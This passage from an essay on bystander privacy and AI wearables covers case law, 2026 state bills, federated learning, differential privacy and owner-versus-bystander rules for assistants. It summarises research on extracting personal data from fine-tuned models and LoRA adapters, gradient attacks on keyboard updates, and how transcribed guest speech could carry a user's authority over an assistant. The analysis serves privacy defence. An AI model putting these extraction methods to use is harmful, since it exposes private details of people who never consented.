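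The Illinois law may already have changed what companies sell. When Ring launched Familiar Faces, it left out Illinois, Texas and the city of Portland, Oregon, all of which restrict face recognition. A letter carrier in Chicago was therefore better protected from the doorbell than one in Los Angeles, without having to sue.

In *Zellmer v. Meta*, a federal appeals court said in 2024 that the statute protects people who don't use the service, too. Clayton Zellmer had no Facebook account, but his friends uploaded photographs of him, and Facebook converted the faces in them into numbers to look for matches among its users. The trial judge had thought it unreasonable to expect Facebook to get consent from total strangers, but the appeals court disagreed. Zellmer still lost, because the numbers Facebook computed for a non-user could not be used to identify him and Facebook did not keep the numbers.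 Glasses that compare a stranger's face and immediately discard the result might avoid liability for the same reasons, but saving a faceprint until someone can put a name to it would be harder to defend.

Whether a vendor "possesses" a template that exists only on the owner's device is disputed. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court ruled for Apple over Face ID, which unlocks a phone with its owner's face. The court held that Apple neither possessed nor collected the data, because users chose to enrol, the data stayed on their phones, and they could delete it. A federal judge reached a similar result in *G.T. v. Samsung* (2024), about a gallery app that grouped photographs by the faces in them. The judge held that Samsung's control of the app did not amount to control of the data the app produced.

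*Hazlitt v. Apple* (2020) had the opposite outcome. Apple's Photos app built face templates from the pictures on a device, and the plaintiffs alleged that users could not turn this off or delete the templates. Because of those allegations, the federal judge let them argue that Apple possessed the templates, even on devices it had sold.

*Barnett* and *Hazlitt* can be reconciled if the test is who actually controls the template. Under that test, Meta would have had more trouble with NameTag than Apple had with Face ID, because Meta could reportedly update the database on the owner's phone. But the Samsung ruling suggests that some judges would require the data itself to leave the device.

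None of this makes the template lawful for the device's owner. The Illinois act counts an individual as a private entity and has no household exemption. If a vendor successfully argues that the host alone possesses Ana's faceprint, Ana might be able to sue her host for not getting a written release. European law tends to do the opposite, often exempting the host and holding the company responsible. Few guests would want to sue a friend over a feature the friend barely understood, so the Illinois act may protect bystanders best when they can sue a company.

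### Who received the voice-assistant money

Two class actions concerned devices that start listening by mistake. In *Lopez v. Apple*, owners alleged that Siri had switched on without its wake phrase, recorded private conversations and passed some of them to contractors. One plaintiff reported seeing ads for a surgical treatment after discussing it with a doctor. Apple denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay $95 million.

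Claimants could ask for up to $20 per device, for up to five devices. They had to have owned or bought a device with Siri between September 2014 and the end of 2024, and to state that it had activated unexpectedly during a private conversation. Anyone who owned no such device was outside the class, even if Siri had recorded them. If the doctor in the plaintiff's account owned no Siri device, only the patient could receive a few dollars from the settlement, although the microphone would have picked up both of them. People outside the class kept the right to sue separately, but they would first have had to find out about the recording.

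Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million over similar claims about Google Assistant, also without admitting wrongdoing. The plaintiffs called the accidental activations "false accepts" and alleged that Google used the recordings for advertising. Court papers described a class of people who had bought Google's devices or been subject to false accepts since May 2016, so some people who never bought a device might qualify. A visitor would still struggle to show that a false accept had recorded them, because any record would be in the owner's account.

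### Notices written for the customer

The legal scholar Takhshid (2024), in *Wearable AI, Bystander Notice, and the Question of Privacy Frictions*, argues that American privacy notices have the wrong audience. Companies tell customers what they collect and ask them to tick a box, but even customers seldom read or understand the text. Wearables make this worse because many have no screen, so the notice appears in an app or on a website rather than on the device itself. People near the device get no notice at all, and the manufacturer makes no binding commitment to them, leaving the responsibility to the wearer. Meta's guidance, for example, asked wearers to respect people's preferences and to switch their glasses off in doctors' offices, locker rooms and places of worship.

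Takhshid wants regulators to require "privacy frictions", meaning steps built into a device that a reasonable bystander would notice. These could vary by product and change over time. A 2009 bill in Congress, which did not pass, proposed a similar requirement that camera phones make an audible sound when taking a picture. Under Takhshid's proposal, a bystander who noticed and did not object would be presumed to have consented. This also has a precedent, since American courts sometimes hold buyers to terms packed inside a box if they had a fair chance to return the product.

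This account of notices is hard to fault, but it would be too pessimistic as an account of American law in general. California's recording rule protects everyone in a confidential conversation, whoever owns the device, and the Illinois act covers people who have never dealt with the company. Brewer could sue Otter without having an account. But the statutes mostly lack the duty Takhshid asks for, to alert people at the time. They let bystanders claim money afterwards, if they find out, and even then the money can go to the owners, as the Siri settlement shows.

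Presumed consent is the weaker half of the proposal. Takhshid concedes that a notice cannot tell a bystander everything an AI device will do with a recording. If most people do not recognise the light on a pair of glasses, as HateAid's survey suggests, their silence is poor evidence that they agree to the recording, let alone to training. Unlike a buyer who can return a boxed product, Ana cannot take back what she has said. Takhshid also defines "bystander" more narrowly than everyday usage does. The term covers people whose information the device seeks, but not those who merely happen to be nearby, such as a couple talking at the next table.

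### What the states did in 2026

California came close to enacting Senate Bill 1130, by State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, which would have banned the sale from 2028 of any wearable recorder without a light, sound or other signal prominent enough to alert a reasonable person nearby. The bill would also have banned disabling the signal. It would have made it a crime, punishable by up to a year in jail and a $1,500 fine, to record people without explicit consent in parts of a shop or office where they reasonably expect privacy. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1130* (2026), passed the Assembly by 57 votes to 14 and the Senate by 29 to 10.

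Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the measure on 30 September 2026. In his letter, he objected that its definition of a wearable recording device was too broad and noted that California already bans recording people without consent in private spaces (Austin, 2026, *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*). He agreed that reports of invasive uses "demand a legislative response" but feared confusion over smartwatches and other common devices (Sataua, 2026, *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules*). TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, had also argued that existing law was enough.

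Newsom was right that the definition was wide, since it covered almost anything worn on the body that can record or transmit sound or video, except traditional wireless headphones and some workplace headsets. But smartwatches are an odd example of overreach, because there is a strong case for requiring a warning signal on a watch that can save a remark after someone has made it. His objection that the bill duplicated existing law applies better to the recording offence than to the rest of the bill, because existing law neither requires recorders to have a signal nor prohibits owners from disabling one. Even the offence may have filled a gap. Consumer Reports, which supported the bill, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that California's ban on secretly filming undressed people might not cover glasses, because the law refers to a concealed camera and glasses are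 in plain view.

The bill would have protected bystanders less than its supporters implied. The committee's analysis criticised the idea that people give up their privacy in public, but the recording offence applied only inside businesses and would not have covered a street or a dinner at home. In July, the committee expected that injured people could sue for the usual $5,000. By September, the recording offence allowed no private lawsuits and did not make manufacturers liable merely for supplying the device or service.

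The text also treated local processing more leniently than uploading. Under the final version, a device "captures" sound or video only if it stores the material or transmits it to another person. The offence would not have covered glasses that described a room to a blind wearer and kept nothing, and the bill separately exempted assistive uses. The offence might also not have covered a device that immediately turned speech into text and deleted the sound, even though the transcript, rather than the sound, would hurt Ana. The drafters seem to have had in mind recordings that people can replay rather than devices that learn.

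Louisiana's House Bill 410, a law in force since 1 August 2026, requires people to say so when they record or transcribe a direct conversation. As introduced, it would have required everyone's consent, but its sponsor, Representative Laurie Schlegel, reduced this to notice, as Hutchinson reported for the Louisiana Illuminator. The original bill also contained a finding that people distinguish between being overheard and having their words permanently preserved, the distinction that matters most for personal memory.

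The exceptions remove much of this protection. The enrolled text of the Louisiana Legislature's *HB No. 410* exempts participants who record in their own homes, workplaces or vehicles. Ana's host would have to tell her about the transcript in a restaurant but not in the host's own home. The act also exempts someone who records a conversation without taking part in it, though Louisiana's older surveillance law still applies to that person. According to the Louisiana Legislature's digest, the act exempts background capture in public places and requires claimants to prove actual damages. Ana may be able to prove damages if she loses her job because the transcript leaked, but probably not if she is only distressed to learn that it exists.

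At least ten states considered bills on smart glasses in 2026, according to LexisNexis' *Privacy concerns about smart glasses catch legislators' eyes*, but most of the bills, including one that Utah enacted, were about schools. A bill that a Pennsylvania House committee advanced in October would require visible recording signals and bar devices from using a non-user's biometric data to identify them, Sataua reports. A rule against identification itself would avoid the argument over who possesses a template, because it would apply whether a stranger's face was matched on the phone or on a server.

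California has one law that gives a non-owner some control over a device. SB 50, which Newsom signed in 2025, lets survivors of domestic violence have an abuser cut off from connected devices, including Ring cameras and Google's home speakers, according to Tech Policy Press' *What tech bills California Governor Newsom signed or vetoed in 2025* (2025). The survivor does not have to prove that a recording was illegal or wait for a settlement. The law covers only abuse, and a dinner guest has no comparable power.

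## Does keeping the data on the device protect the people it describes?

Meta's main defence of NameTag was that the faceprints would stay on the owner's phone. Whether a similar promise helps Ana depends on whom she wants to keep her diagnosis from: the vendor, a thief or hacker, a court or police force, or the host who recorded it.

### Who can still read the transcript

Local storage protects people best against the vendor. If the transcript never leaves the phone, no contractor can review it and no company can train on it. But, as with NameTag, a software update could change that.

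Keeping the data on the device gives mixed protection against outside attackers. A break-in at one phone exposes one household, rather than the millions that a break-in at a vendor can expose. But someone who wants to know about Ana specifically may find her host's phone an easier target than a company's servers. An adapter is also easy to steal because it is only a few megabytes, and *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) points out that those megabytes capture just what was new in the owner's data.

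Local storage mainly changes whom courts and the police have to ask. They can demand a cloud transcript from the vendor, but to get a local one they need the phone or the owner's cooperation. In the United States, police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Riley v. California* (2014). That rule protects the host, but Ana usually can't invoke it because the phone isn't hers. The host can also hand over the transcript without asking her.

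Local storage gives Ana no protection from the host, and in an abusive household it can leave the victim worse off. Suppose someone lives with a controlling partner who owns the speaker, the cameras and a wristband that transcribes conversation. The partner can search for who visited and what the victim told a sister on the phone. If the records are in the cloud, the victim can at least ask the company to provide a copy or delete them, and the police may be able to get them even after the partner wipes the phone. California's SB 50 also depends on a company that can cut off the abuser's access. If everything runs on the partner's phone, the company may have no records to hand over or access to cut off.

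Cloud storage would be no safer, since the partner could search a cloud transcript just as easily and more people might see it. A device that kept nothing would protect a victim much better than either.

### Getting training data back out of a model

Anyone who steals a transcript can read it, but recovering information from an adapter takes some work. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to the text it trained on. An attacker can therefore type the start of a sentence, such as "Ana's email address is", and check which endings now have the highest probability.

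Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, measured how well an attacker can recover personal details from a fine-tuned model. They took medical questions from Reddit, assigned them to invented people, and added exchanges in which an assistant used those people's details, for example to edit an email to a doctor. They then fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on the conversations and attacked it knowing only a person's name. The correct email address was among the attack's 50 best guesses 15.85% of the time.

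The original model, which had not been trained on these people's records, got 7.88% of the email addresses right, because email addresses often resemble names. Fine-tuning therefore added about eight percentage points. Attackers almost never recovered dates of birth, which can't be guessed from a name. Those who already had the record with the personal details blanked out recovered more email addresses, and fine-tuning added 11.8 percentage points to their success rate.

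Fine-tuning also caused more leakage in larger models. When the attacker knew a summary of the person's symptoms and had five guesses, fine-tuning raised the success rate for recovering email addresses by 13.84 points in a 14-billion-parameter model and by 4.78 points in a 7-billion-parameter one. It did not raise the rate in a 3-billion-parameter model, which is about the largest that phones can train today. Personal models may therefore start to leak more as phones become able to train larger ones.

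Furukawa and Oprea retrained all of the model's weights. Training an adapter changes far fewer, and most of the evidence suggests it leaks less. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) tested membership inference, in which an attacker already has a text and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen texts, the attack identified 99.0% of the training texts after full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B, but only 17.6% after training with a LoRA adapter. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) also found LoRA "highly resistant" to attacks that try to extract the text itself.

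An adapter can sometimes leak more text than full fine-tuning does. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested models that can fill a gap anywhere in a text. In one of them, the adapter leaked fewer email addresses than full fine-tuning did (4.55% against 6.33% at best) but reproduced more passages word for word (0.72% against 0.41%). In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) found that attacks on adapters improve when the attacker can compare the adapted model with the original. Phones are vulnerable to this because their base weights are identical, so an attacker could probably get the original from another phone.

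Even a small adapter may have room for Ana's remark. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) found that adapters trained to memorise random text store 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter. Even the thinnest possible adapter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model held about 2.3 million bits. If English takes roughly one bit per character once the model has predicted the obvious parts, that is enough for about 23,000 remarks of 100 characters.

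Normal training uses only part of a model's capacity to memorize data. But when Tan and colleagues planted secrets in the training data for an ordinary task, a model given supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. A model trained with a form of reinforcement learning stored none, because it learned only from rewards for its own answers and almost never produced a secret. A vendor could therefore reduce the risk by training on the owner's ratings of answers instead of on transcripts, although generating enough answers to rate would use a lot of battery.

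### When is a model anonymous?

These leakage rates matter legally in Europe because the GDPR does not cover anonymous data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which Hamburg cited against Meta, sets the test for whether a model is anonymous. For every person in the training data, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and whether outsiders might get hold of the model.

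The EDPB holds that a model cannot be anonymous if its purpose is to supply personal data about people it was trained on, even if nobody attacks it to extract that data. One of its examples is a model that answers questions about a specific person with data from its training. An adapter meant to help the host remember Ana's health would answer questions about her in the same way.

An adapter meant only to copy the host's writing style is more likely to pass the test, but it would probably fail too. The people who might extract Ana's data include the host, who knows her, was at the dinner and has the adapter on a phone. A detection rate of 17.6% is hard to call insignificant, and the test applies to each person rather than to the average. In theory a vendor could show that an adapter leaks nothing, but it would have to test every owner's adapter separately.

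While the adapter stays on the host's phone, the answer may not matter much, because the household exemption probably applies anyway. It matters more if the phone backs up the adapter to the vendor in a form the vendor can open. The vendor would then hold personal data about Ana without having received a recording of her.

### What an update reveals

In 2022, Suliman and Leith showed that federated updates to the next-word model in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, could reveal what people had typed. *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning* (Suliman, Leith and Halimi, 2023) examined why the attack worked and whether secure aggregation would stop it.

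The last layer of Gboard's model had a bias for each of the 9,502 words in its dictionary, a number that raises or lowers that word's score. Training changes each bias according to its gradient, which for word $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} \;=\; \sum_{t} \bigl(p_t(i) - \mathbf{1}[c_t = i]\bigr)$$

Here $L$ is the model's total error, $p_t(i)$ is the probability that the model gave word $i$ at position $t$, and $c_t$ is the word the user typed there. The last term is 1 if the two words match and 0 otherwise. Suppose a message has ten words and the model gives "seizure" a probability of 0.001 at every position. The gradient is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 if the user never typed the word, and 0.01 − 1 = −0.99 if the user typed it once. The server can therefore find the typed words by looking for negative numbers, then use the language model itself to arrange them into likely sentences.

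In simulations with text from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, combining more clients' updates weakened the attack only if the model's last layer had no bias. With the bias, secure aggregation appeared to add no protection. That conclusion may be slightly too harsh, because a combined update shows that someone in the group typed "seizure" without showing who. But Suliman and colleagues also found that the keyboard sent Google device identifiers and records of its training activity, and that Google's server could decide which devices trained together. In their view, federated learning requires so much trust in the company that it may be no more private than sending the data to a server that erases it right after training.

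This attack would not recover Ana's remark from an update to a wake-phrase detector, because the detector doesn't have a separate output for each word in a dictionary. Other attacks might work on adapters. *MineGrad* (2026) shows that an attacker who tampers with the base model and the LoRA modules before training can recover the data that people then use for fine-tuning. In a federated system, the company that supplies the model would be well placed to do this.

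### Adding up updates without seeing them

In the version of secure aggregation that Google researchers published in 2017, devices hide their updates by adding random numbers that cancel out when the updates are summed.

Suppose speakers A, B and C have updates of 2, 5 and 1, and that all sums keep only the last two digits.

1. Each pair of speakers agrees on a random number that the server cannot work out: 40 for A and B, 17 for A and C, and 88 for B and C.
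2. In each pair, one speaker adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it. A sends 2 + 40 + 17 = 59. B sends 5 − 40 + 88 = 53. C gets 1 − 17 − 88 = −104, which wraps round to 96.
3. The server adds 59, 53 and 96 to get 208 and keeps the last two digits, 08. This is the sum of 2, 5 and 1, because every random number was added once and subtracted once.

If C loses its connection before sending, the numbers 17 and 88 no longer cancel. To prepare for this, the speakers first exchange pieces of the secrets that generate their random numbers. If one drops out, the others can use these pieces to help the server remove the uncancelled numbers. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) reports that this requires devices to stay online for several rounds, which has limited the method's use.

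Their newer protocol needs only one message from each device. The server adds up the encrypted messages, and the encryption keys add up along with them. Small committees of devices hold hints that unlock only the total, with random noise added. Google is using the protocol for statistics about how well Android's safety features work, not for training models.

Neither version helps much if the other devices are fake. Suliman and colleagues describe an attack in which a dishonest server fills the group with invented devices that send zeros, so the total equals one real person's update. Hiding individual updates also makes it harder for an honest server to notice a malicious update.

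### What differential privacy promises

Secure aggregation does not make the total itself any less revealing. Differential privacy does. Formally, a training procedure $M$ that involves some randomness is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

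In federated learning, the unit of protection is usually all the data on one user's device. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a user's participation can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance $\delta$. The system achieves this by limiting the size of each user's update and then adding enough random noise to mask any one of them.

Google has launched more than thirty Gboard language models with guarantees of this kind, according to Daly and colleagues. Their values of $\varepsilon$ range from 0.994 to 13.69, with $\delta$ at one in ten billion. The lowest value permits a ratio of 2.7 and the highest a ratio of about 880,000, which is a very weak guarantee. These are worst-case limits, and the real leakage may be far smaller.

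The guarantees also assume that Google's server adds the noise. Phones can add noise themselves, but in the systems Daly and colleagues describe, they added too little for a meaningful formal guarantee. Takagi and Hasegawa (2026), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, propose that a protected part of the server's hardware produce proofs of what the server did, and that some of the phones check them.

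Google is also moving towards trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off areas of a processor that can prove to a phone which program they are running. The phone encrypts its data so that only programs it has approved can open it. This would let outsiders confirm that the server adds the noise, and it would let Google train much larger models than phones can handle.

In the federated design that Daly and colleagues outline for large models, the phone uploads its data in encrypted form and the server does the training. The words of a bystander like Ana could then leave the host's phone, although Google could not read them if the hardware worked as intended. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding flaws that let information leak out of such hardware, so they combine it with encryption.

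### One bystander on twenty devices

A privacy guarantee for each device user covers everything on that user's device, including the voices of guests. A guest recorded only by her host's device gets the same protection as the host. The protection is weaker for people recorded by many users' devices, such as a letter carrier who appears on the doorbell cameras of a whole street or a teacher who is in the recordings of twenty families.

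Suppose $k$ users' devices have captured the same bystander. To compare a model trained with her data to one trained without it, remove her from one device at a time. Each removal can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$, so $k$ removals can change it by a factor of up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. The allowance grows as well, to $\delta(e^{k\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta$ at one in ten billion, the bystander's guarantee weakens like this:

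| Devices that captured her | Permitted ratio | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 5 | 148 | about 1 in 117 million |
| 10 | about 22,000 | about 1 in 780,000 |
| 20 | about 485 million | about 1 in 35 |

With 20 devices, the guarantee would still hold even if her data turned a result with a one-in-500-million chance into a near certainty. The limit is too loose to rule out the model revealing something about her, whether or not it does, even though each of the twenty owners still has a strong guarantee.

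To give her a ratio of 2.7, the vendor would have to set $\varepsilon$ at 0.05 for each user, which takes roughly twenty times as much noise and could make the model useless. It could instead treat each bystander as a unit and limit her total influence across all devices, but every device would then need a template of her face or voice, which is also the problem with a register of refusals.

### Can anyone delete a bystander's trace?

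If Ana asks her host to delete the remark, the host can do this most easily when the device stored it as a note. Even then, the device may have copied the diagnosis into a daily summary, a draft email or a backup.

A face template is just as easy to delete from one phone, but if the phone has copied it to a second device or the vendor's cloud, deleting one copy may leave the others. The software can also compute the template again as long as the host keeps photographs of Ana. And Ana can't change her face the way she could change a leaked password.

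Personal data is hardest to remove from a model's weights. Machine unlearning adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, but the results for small models are modest. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for a one-billion-parameter model on German hospital discharge summaries. They gave the model the text just before a patient's or doctor's name, along with the name's first letter, and counted how often it completed the name correctly.

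An ordinary adapter completed 45.6 names on average. Unlearning, which lowered the model's scores for selected names, reduced that to 29.0, and training the model to prefer text with the names masked reduced it to 31.0. Training with differential privacy from the start gave the lowest count, 27.3, which is only about 40% below the ordinary adapter's.

However, the treated models may not have memorized all the remaining names. The base model, which had never trained on the summaries, completed 25, presumably by guessing common names. Compared with that baseline, the treated models had lost most of what the training added. In one run on an eight-billion-parameter model, preference training cut the count from 48 to 3, although models of that size are too large to train on an iPhone.

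None of this quite tests Ana's request. Szep and colleagues tried to make the model forget one set of names, then tried to extract a different set, so they measured whether a model becomes less likely to reveal names in general, not whether it can forget one guest.

For a small personal adapter, retraining overnight without Ana's remark removes it more reliably than unlearning does, but the host has to keep the original records of what every other guest said.

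*Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) proposes personalising a model through separate adapters and "deletable user proxies". A similar design for bystanders could give each guest a separate adapter, so that the host could make the device forget Ana by deleting one file. But that file would also be a profile of Ana, containing everything the device had learned about her, and the design would need a rule for where to store a remark about two guests.

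Neither the device's owner nor a guest it recorded can get a shared model changed. Google won't retrain a model used by millions to remove one guest's remark. Strong differential privacy makes this less of a problem, because the model would be nearly the same if she had never been recorded, but that protection weakens with each additional device that recorded her.

Ana would also struggle to check whether a deletion had worked. She could run a membership test on the host's adapter, if the host agreed. But the test that Ilić and colleagues built missed more than four in five of the texts used to train a LoRA adapter, so a negative result would be very weak evidence that the deletion had worked.

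## Whose interests should the model serve when the owner's and a bystander's conflict?

Before anyone can delete Ana's remark, someone has to decide that the device should forget it. Her host may want to keep it, perhaps to look after her or to gossip, and whatever the model does with the record will favour either Ana or her host. Lawyers, philosophers and AI developers have defended four general answers, three of which reduce to simple decision rules.

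### Loyalty to the owner alone

Defending Queen Caroline before the House of Lords in 1820, the barrister Henry Brougham said that an advocate "knows but one person in all the world, and that person is his client". A device built on the same principle would consider every available action $a$ and pick the one with the greatest benefit to its owner, $U_o(a)$:

$$\max_a \; U_o(a)$$

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of whatever he needs to remember, such as the address of a museum. They argue that the notebook is part of his mind because he relies on it as other people rely on memory. If they are right, a guest who erases a page is tampering with Otto's memory. Clark and Chalmers weren't writing about recordings of other people, but their argument applies well to an owner with a failing memory.

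A model that puts its owner first is also predictable, and it prevents bystanders from abusing a veto over what the model remembers. With such a veto, a landlord who threatened a tenant could make the tenant's smart glasses delete their record of the threat.

But even lawyers don't go as far as Brougham. The American Bar Association's model rules let a lawyer reveal a client's secret to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, and they forbid gathering evidence in ways that violate someone else's legal rights. The notebook comparison also fails for ambient recording. Otto writes down what he noticed, but a wristband left on the table records what Ana tells another guest after the host has gone to open the wine, so the transcript contains things the host never heard and can't remember.

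### Limits on harm, and weighted sums

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, is the clearest advocate of loyalty limited by duties to others. As Lawfare notes, it compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. As a decision rule, this is

$$\max_a \; U_o(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H_b(a) \le h \ \text{ for every bystander } b$$

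where $H_b(a)$ is the harm to bystander $b$ and $h$ is the most harm the device may do to any one person. Most people judge a friend or a secretary in roughly this way. The difficulty is that somebody has to choose $h$, and it will usually be the vendor. The device must also estimate the harm, often without the facts it needs. It may have no idea that Ana's employer knows her host.

A third position starts from the kitchen speaker, which serves everyone in the home, whoever paid for it. With several principals, the natural rule is to maximise a weighted sum of their benefits:

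$$\max_a \; \sum_i w_i \, U_i(a)$$

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for using a weighted sum of people's interests in 1955. He showed that if each person and the group choose consistently under uncertainty, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group must be maximising such a sum, though the theorem does not determine the weights. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that when principals hold different beliefs about the world, a policy that is efficient for all of them must gradually give more weight to whoever's predictions come true. Two partners could therefore agree on fair terms for a device and later find that it favours the one who predicted better.

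The three rules can lead to different decisions about Ana's remark. The scores below are invented and based on the assumption that she minds a short reminder much less than a full transcript.

| Action | Effect on the host | Effect on Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the full transcript | +5 | −8 |
| Keep only a reminder to avoid strobe lights | +2 | −3 |
| Delete everything | 0 | 0 |

A loyal device keeps the transcript, while a device with a harm limit of 3 keeps only the reminder. A device that weights the two people equally deletes everything, because that totals 0, compared with −3 for keeping the transcript and −1 for keeping only the reminder.

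The last result is sensitive to the weights. If the host's weight is $w$ and Ana's is $1-w$, deletion wins when $w$ is below 0.6, the reminder wins between 0.6 and 0.625, and the transcript wins above 0.625. A small change in $w$, which neither of them can see, can therefore move the device from complete deletion to complete retention. If the device serves only the household, Ana's weight is zero, so she is no better off than under pure loyalty.

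Weighted sums also let several people's smaller gains outweigh a guest's larger loss. If three more people in the home would each gain 5 from the transcript, the equal-weight total becomes 20 − 8 = 12, and the device keeps the transcript. The harm limit still rules out keeping it, because Ana's loss is the same however many people gain.

### The norms of the setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity judges a flow of information by whether it fits the norms of the setting it came from, rather than by adding up benefits. Those norms cover whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes, such as in confidence. Ana's doctor can properly tell her the diagnosis, and she can properly tell a friend at dinner. It would be wrong for the friend to tell Ana's employer, even if the employer turned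 out not to care, so the device does not have to predict the harm.

Scientific American quotes Nissenbaum's prediction that information flows that violate "entrenched norms" will lead to "protest and complaint". This happened with Google Glass, the camera glasses of the early 2010s, when some bars and cinemas banned wearers.

Wang and colleagues use the theory to propose that glasses behave differently depending on the place. In public they would give a simple visible signal, in semi-public places they would support some negotiation, and in sensitive places they would protect people automatically. But Wang and colleagues also point out that no one has defined the terms on which information from ubiquitous recording should flow. People have long-standing expectations about what a friend may repeat, but none about whether a friend's glasses may keep the conversation word for word for a year.

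Existing norms can also be bad. In a controlling household, everyone may be used to one partner demanding an account of every phone call. Nissenbaum can answer this objection because her theory gives existing norms only a presumption in their favor. People can overturn it by showing that another practice better serves those involved and the purpose of the setting. This is a good answer, but it brings back much of the weighing of interests that the theory seemed to avoid.

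### Four requests

| Request | Owner's benefit only | Benefit within a harm limit | Weighted sum | Norms of the setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guest asks the device to forget a remark | Keep it unless the owner agrees | Keep only what could do the guest little harm | Depends on whether guests have any weight | Let the host recall it, but don't pass it on |
| One partner asks what the other told a sister | Answer the account holder | Answer unless serious harm looks likely | Depends on the partners' weights | Refuse, since the asker was not in the conversation |
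| A parent asks what a 16-year-old told a friend | Answer | Report danger and withhold what could hurt the teenager | Depends on the teenager's weight | Withhold ordinary talk, report danger |
| An employer asks what a worker said on a break | Answer | Refuse if it could cost the worker the job | Depends on whether the worker has any weight | Refuse where breaks are private |

People can't forget on request, so a guest who confides in a friend normally asks for discretion instead. That favours letting the host remember the diagnosis but stopping the device from mentioning it in a draft email. The exact transcript is harder to judge, because until recently dinner hosts didn't have one. A reasonable compromise is for Ana's request to lock the passage and prompt the host to decide whether to delete it. Under the same rule, the landlord in the earlier example could ask for a deletion but couldn't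 carry it out.

Pure loyalty is hard to apply to the second request because a couple's speaker may have two owners. The speaker would probably obey whoever set up the account. The harm limit is not much safer, since a device has little evidence of whether a couple is happy or one of them is afraid. Contextual integrity works best here because a device can often establish who took part in a conversation. If Lee told Sam something, repeating it to Sam reveals nothing new, but if Lee told a sister on the phone, Sam would be a new recipient.

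Staying silent can harm a teenager. A device that heard a 16-year-old talk about suicide and told nobody would fail under every rule except a very narrow reading of loyalty. The closest published guidance covers teenagers who are the users. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles in December 2025 under which its models should encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults when a credible risk arises. A teenager who is encouraged to talk to a parent still controls what to say, but loses that control if the device reports to the parent. Reporting a short list of dangers is easier to defend if the teenager knew the list beforehand.

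In the fourth case, a company owns the glasses and an employee wears them. Under pure loyalty, the device gives the employer information about the employee, who then needs protection as much as any bystander does. Contextual integrity can protect the employee where people expect privacy on a break. It protects much less in a warehouse where the company has monitored everything for years, because monitoring has become the norm there.

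### What developers tell their models to do

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes Claude's principals from people whose interests count but who give no orders. When Claude interprets a conversation, the person who asked for the translation is a principal and the other speaker is not. When it negotiates, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

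An instruction from anyone who is not a principal counts as information. If Ana told an assistant running on Claude to forget her remark, it should consider her wish but need not obey it. It should also care about her wellbeing, but the document deliberately sets no figure like $h$ for how much. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to rules because rules often fail in situations nobody foresaw, and they accept that this makes the assistant less predictable. Some of that unpredictability would fall on Ana, who can't know in advance what the assistant will decide.

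When an employer supplies the glasses, the constitution gives the employer considerable power. A business that deploys Claude is an "operator", and Claude should treat its messages like those of a relatively trusted manager. The worker would be a user, who gets somewhat less latitude by default. Operators cannot remove some user protections, including Claude's refusal to help with illegal action against users, such as unauthorised data collection. A customer the worker serves is neither operator nor user, and is covered only by Claude's general concern for third parties.

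OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is closer to the loyalty position. It describes the assistant as fundamentally a tool to empower users and developers, and it ranks instructions in a chain of command: fixed "root" rules, OpenAI's system-level rules, developers' instructions, users' instructions and lastly guidelines. Instructions in images, audio and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher in the chain grants it.

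The authority a model gives to speech can depend on how an engineer passes the microphone's input to it. A voice assistant has to treat some speech as the user's instructions, or its owner could not talk to it. If the host's glasses transcribe the whole table and insert the text, unquoted, into the user's message, a guest like Ana who says "delete that" has the host's authority. If the same words arrive as a sound file attached to the message, they have no authority. The chain of command also allows a better arrangement, in which the host gives guests standing permission to delete their own remarks.

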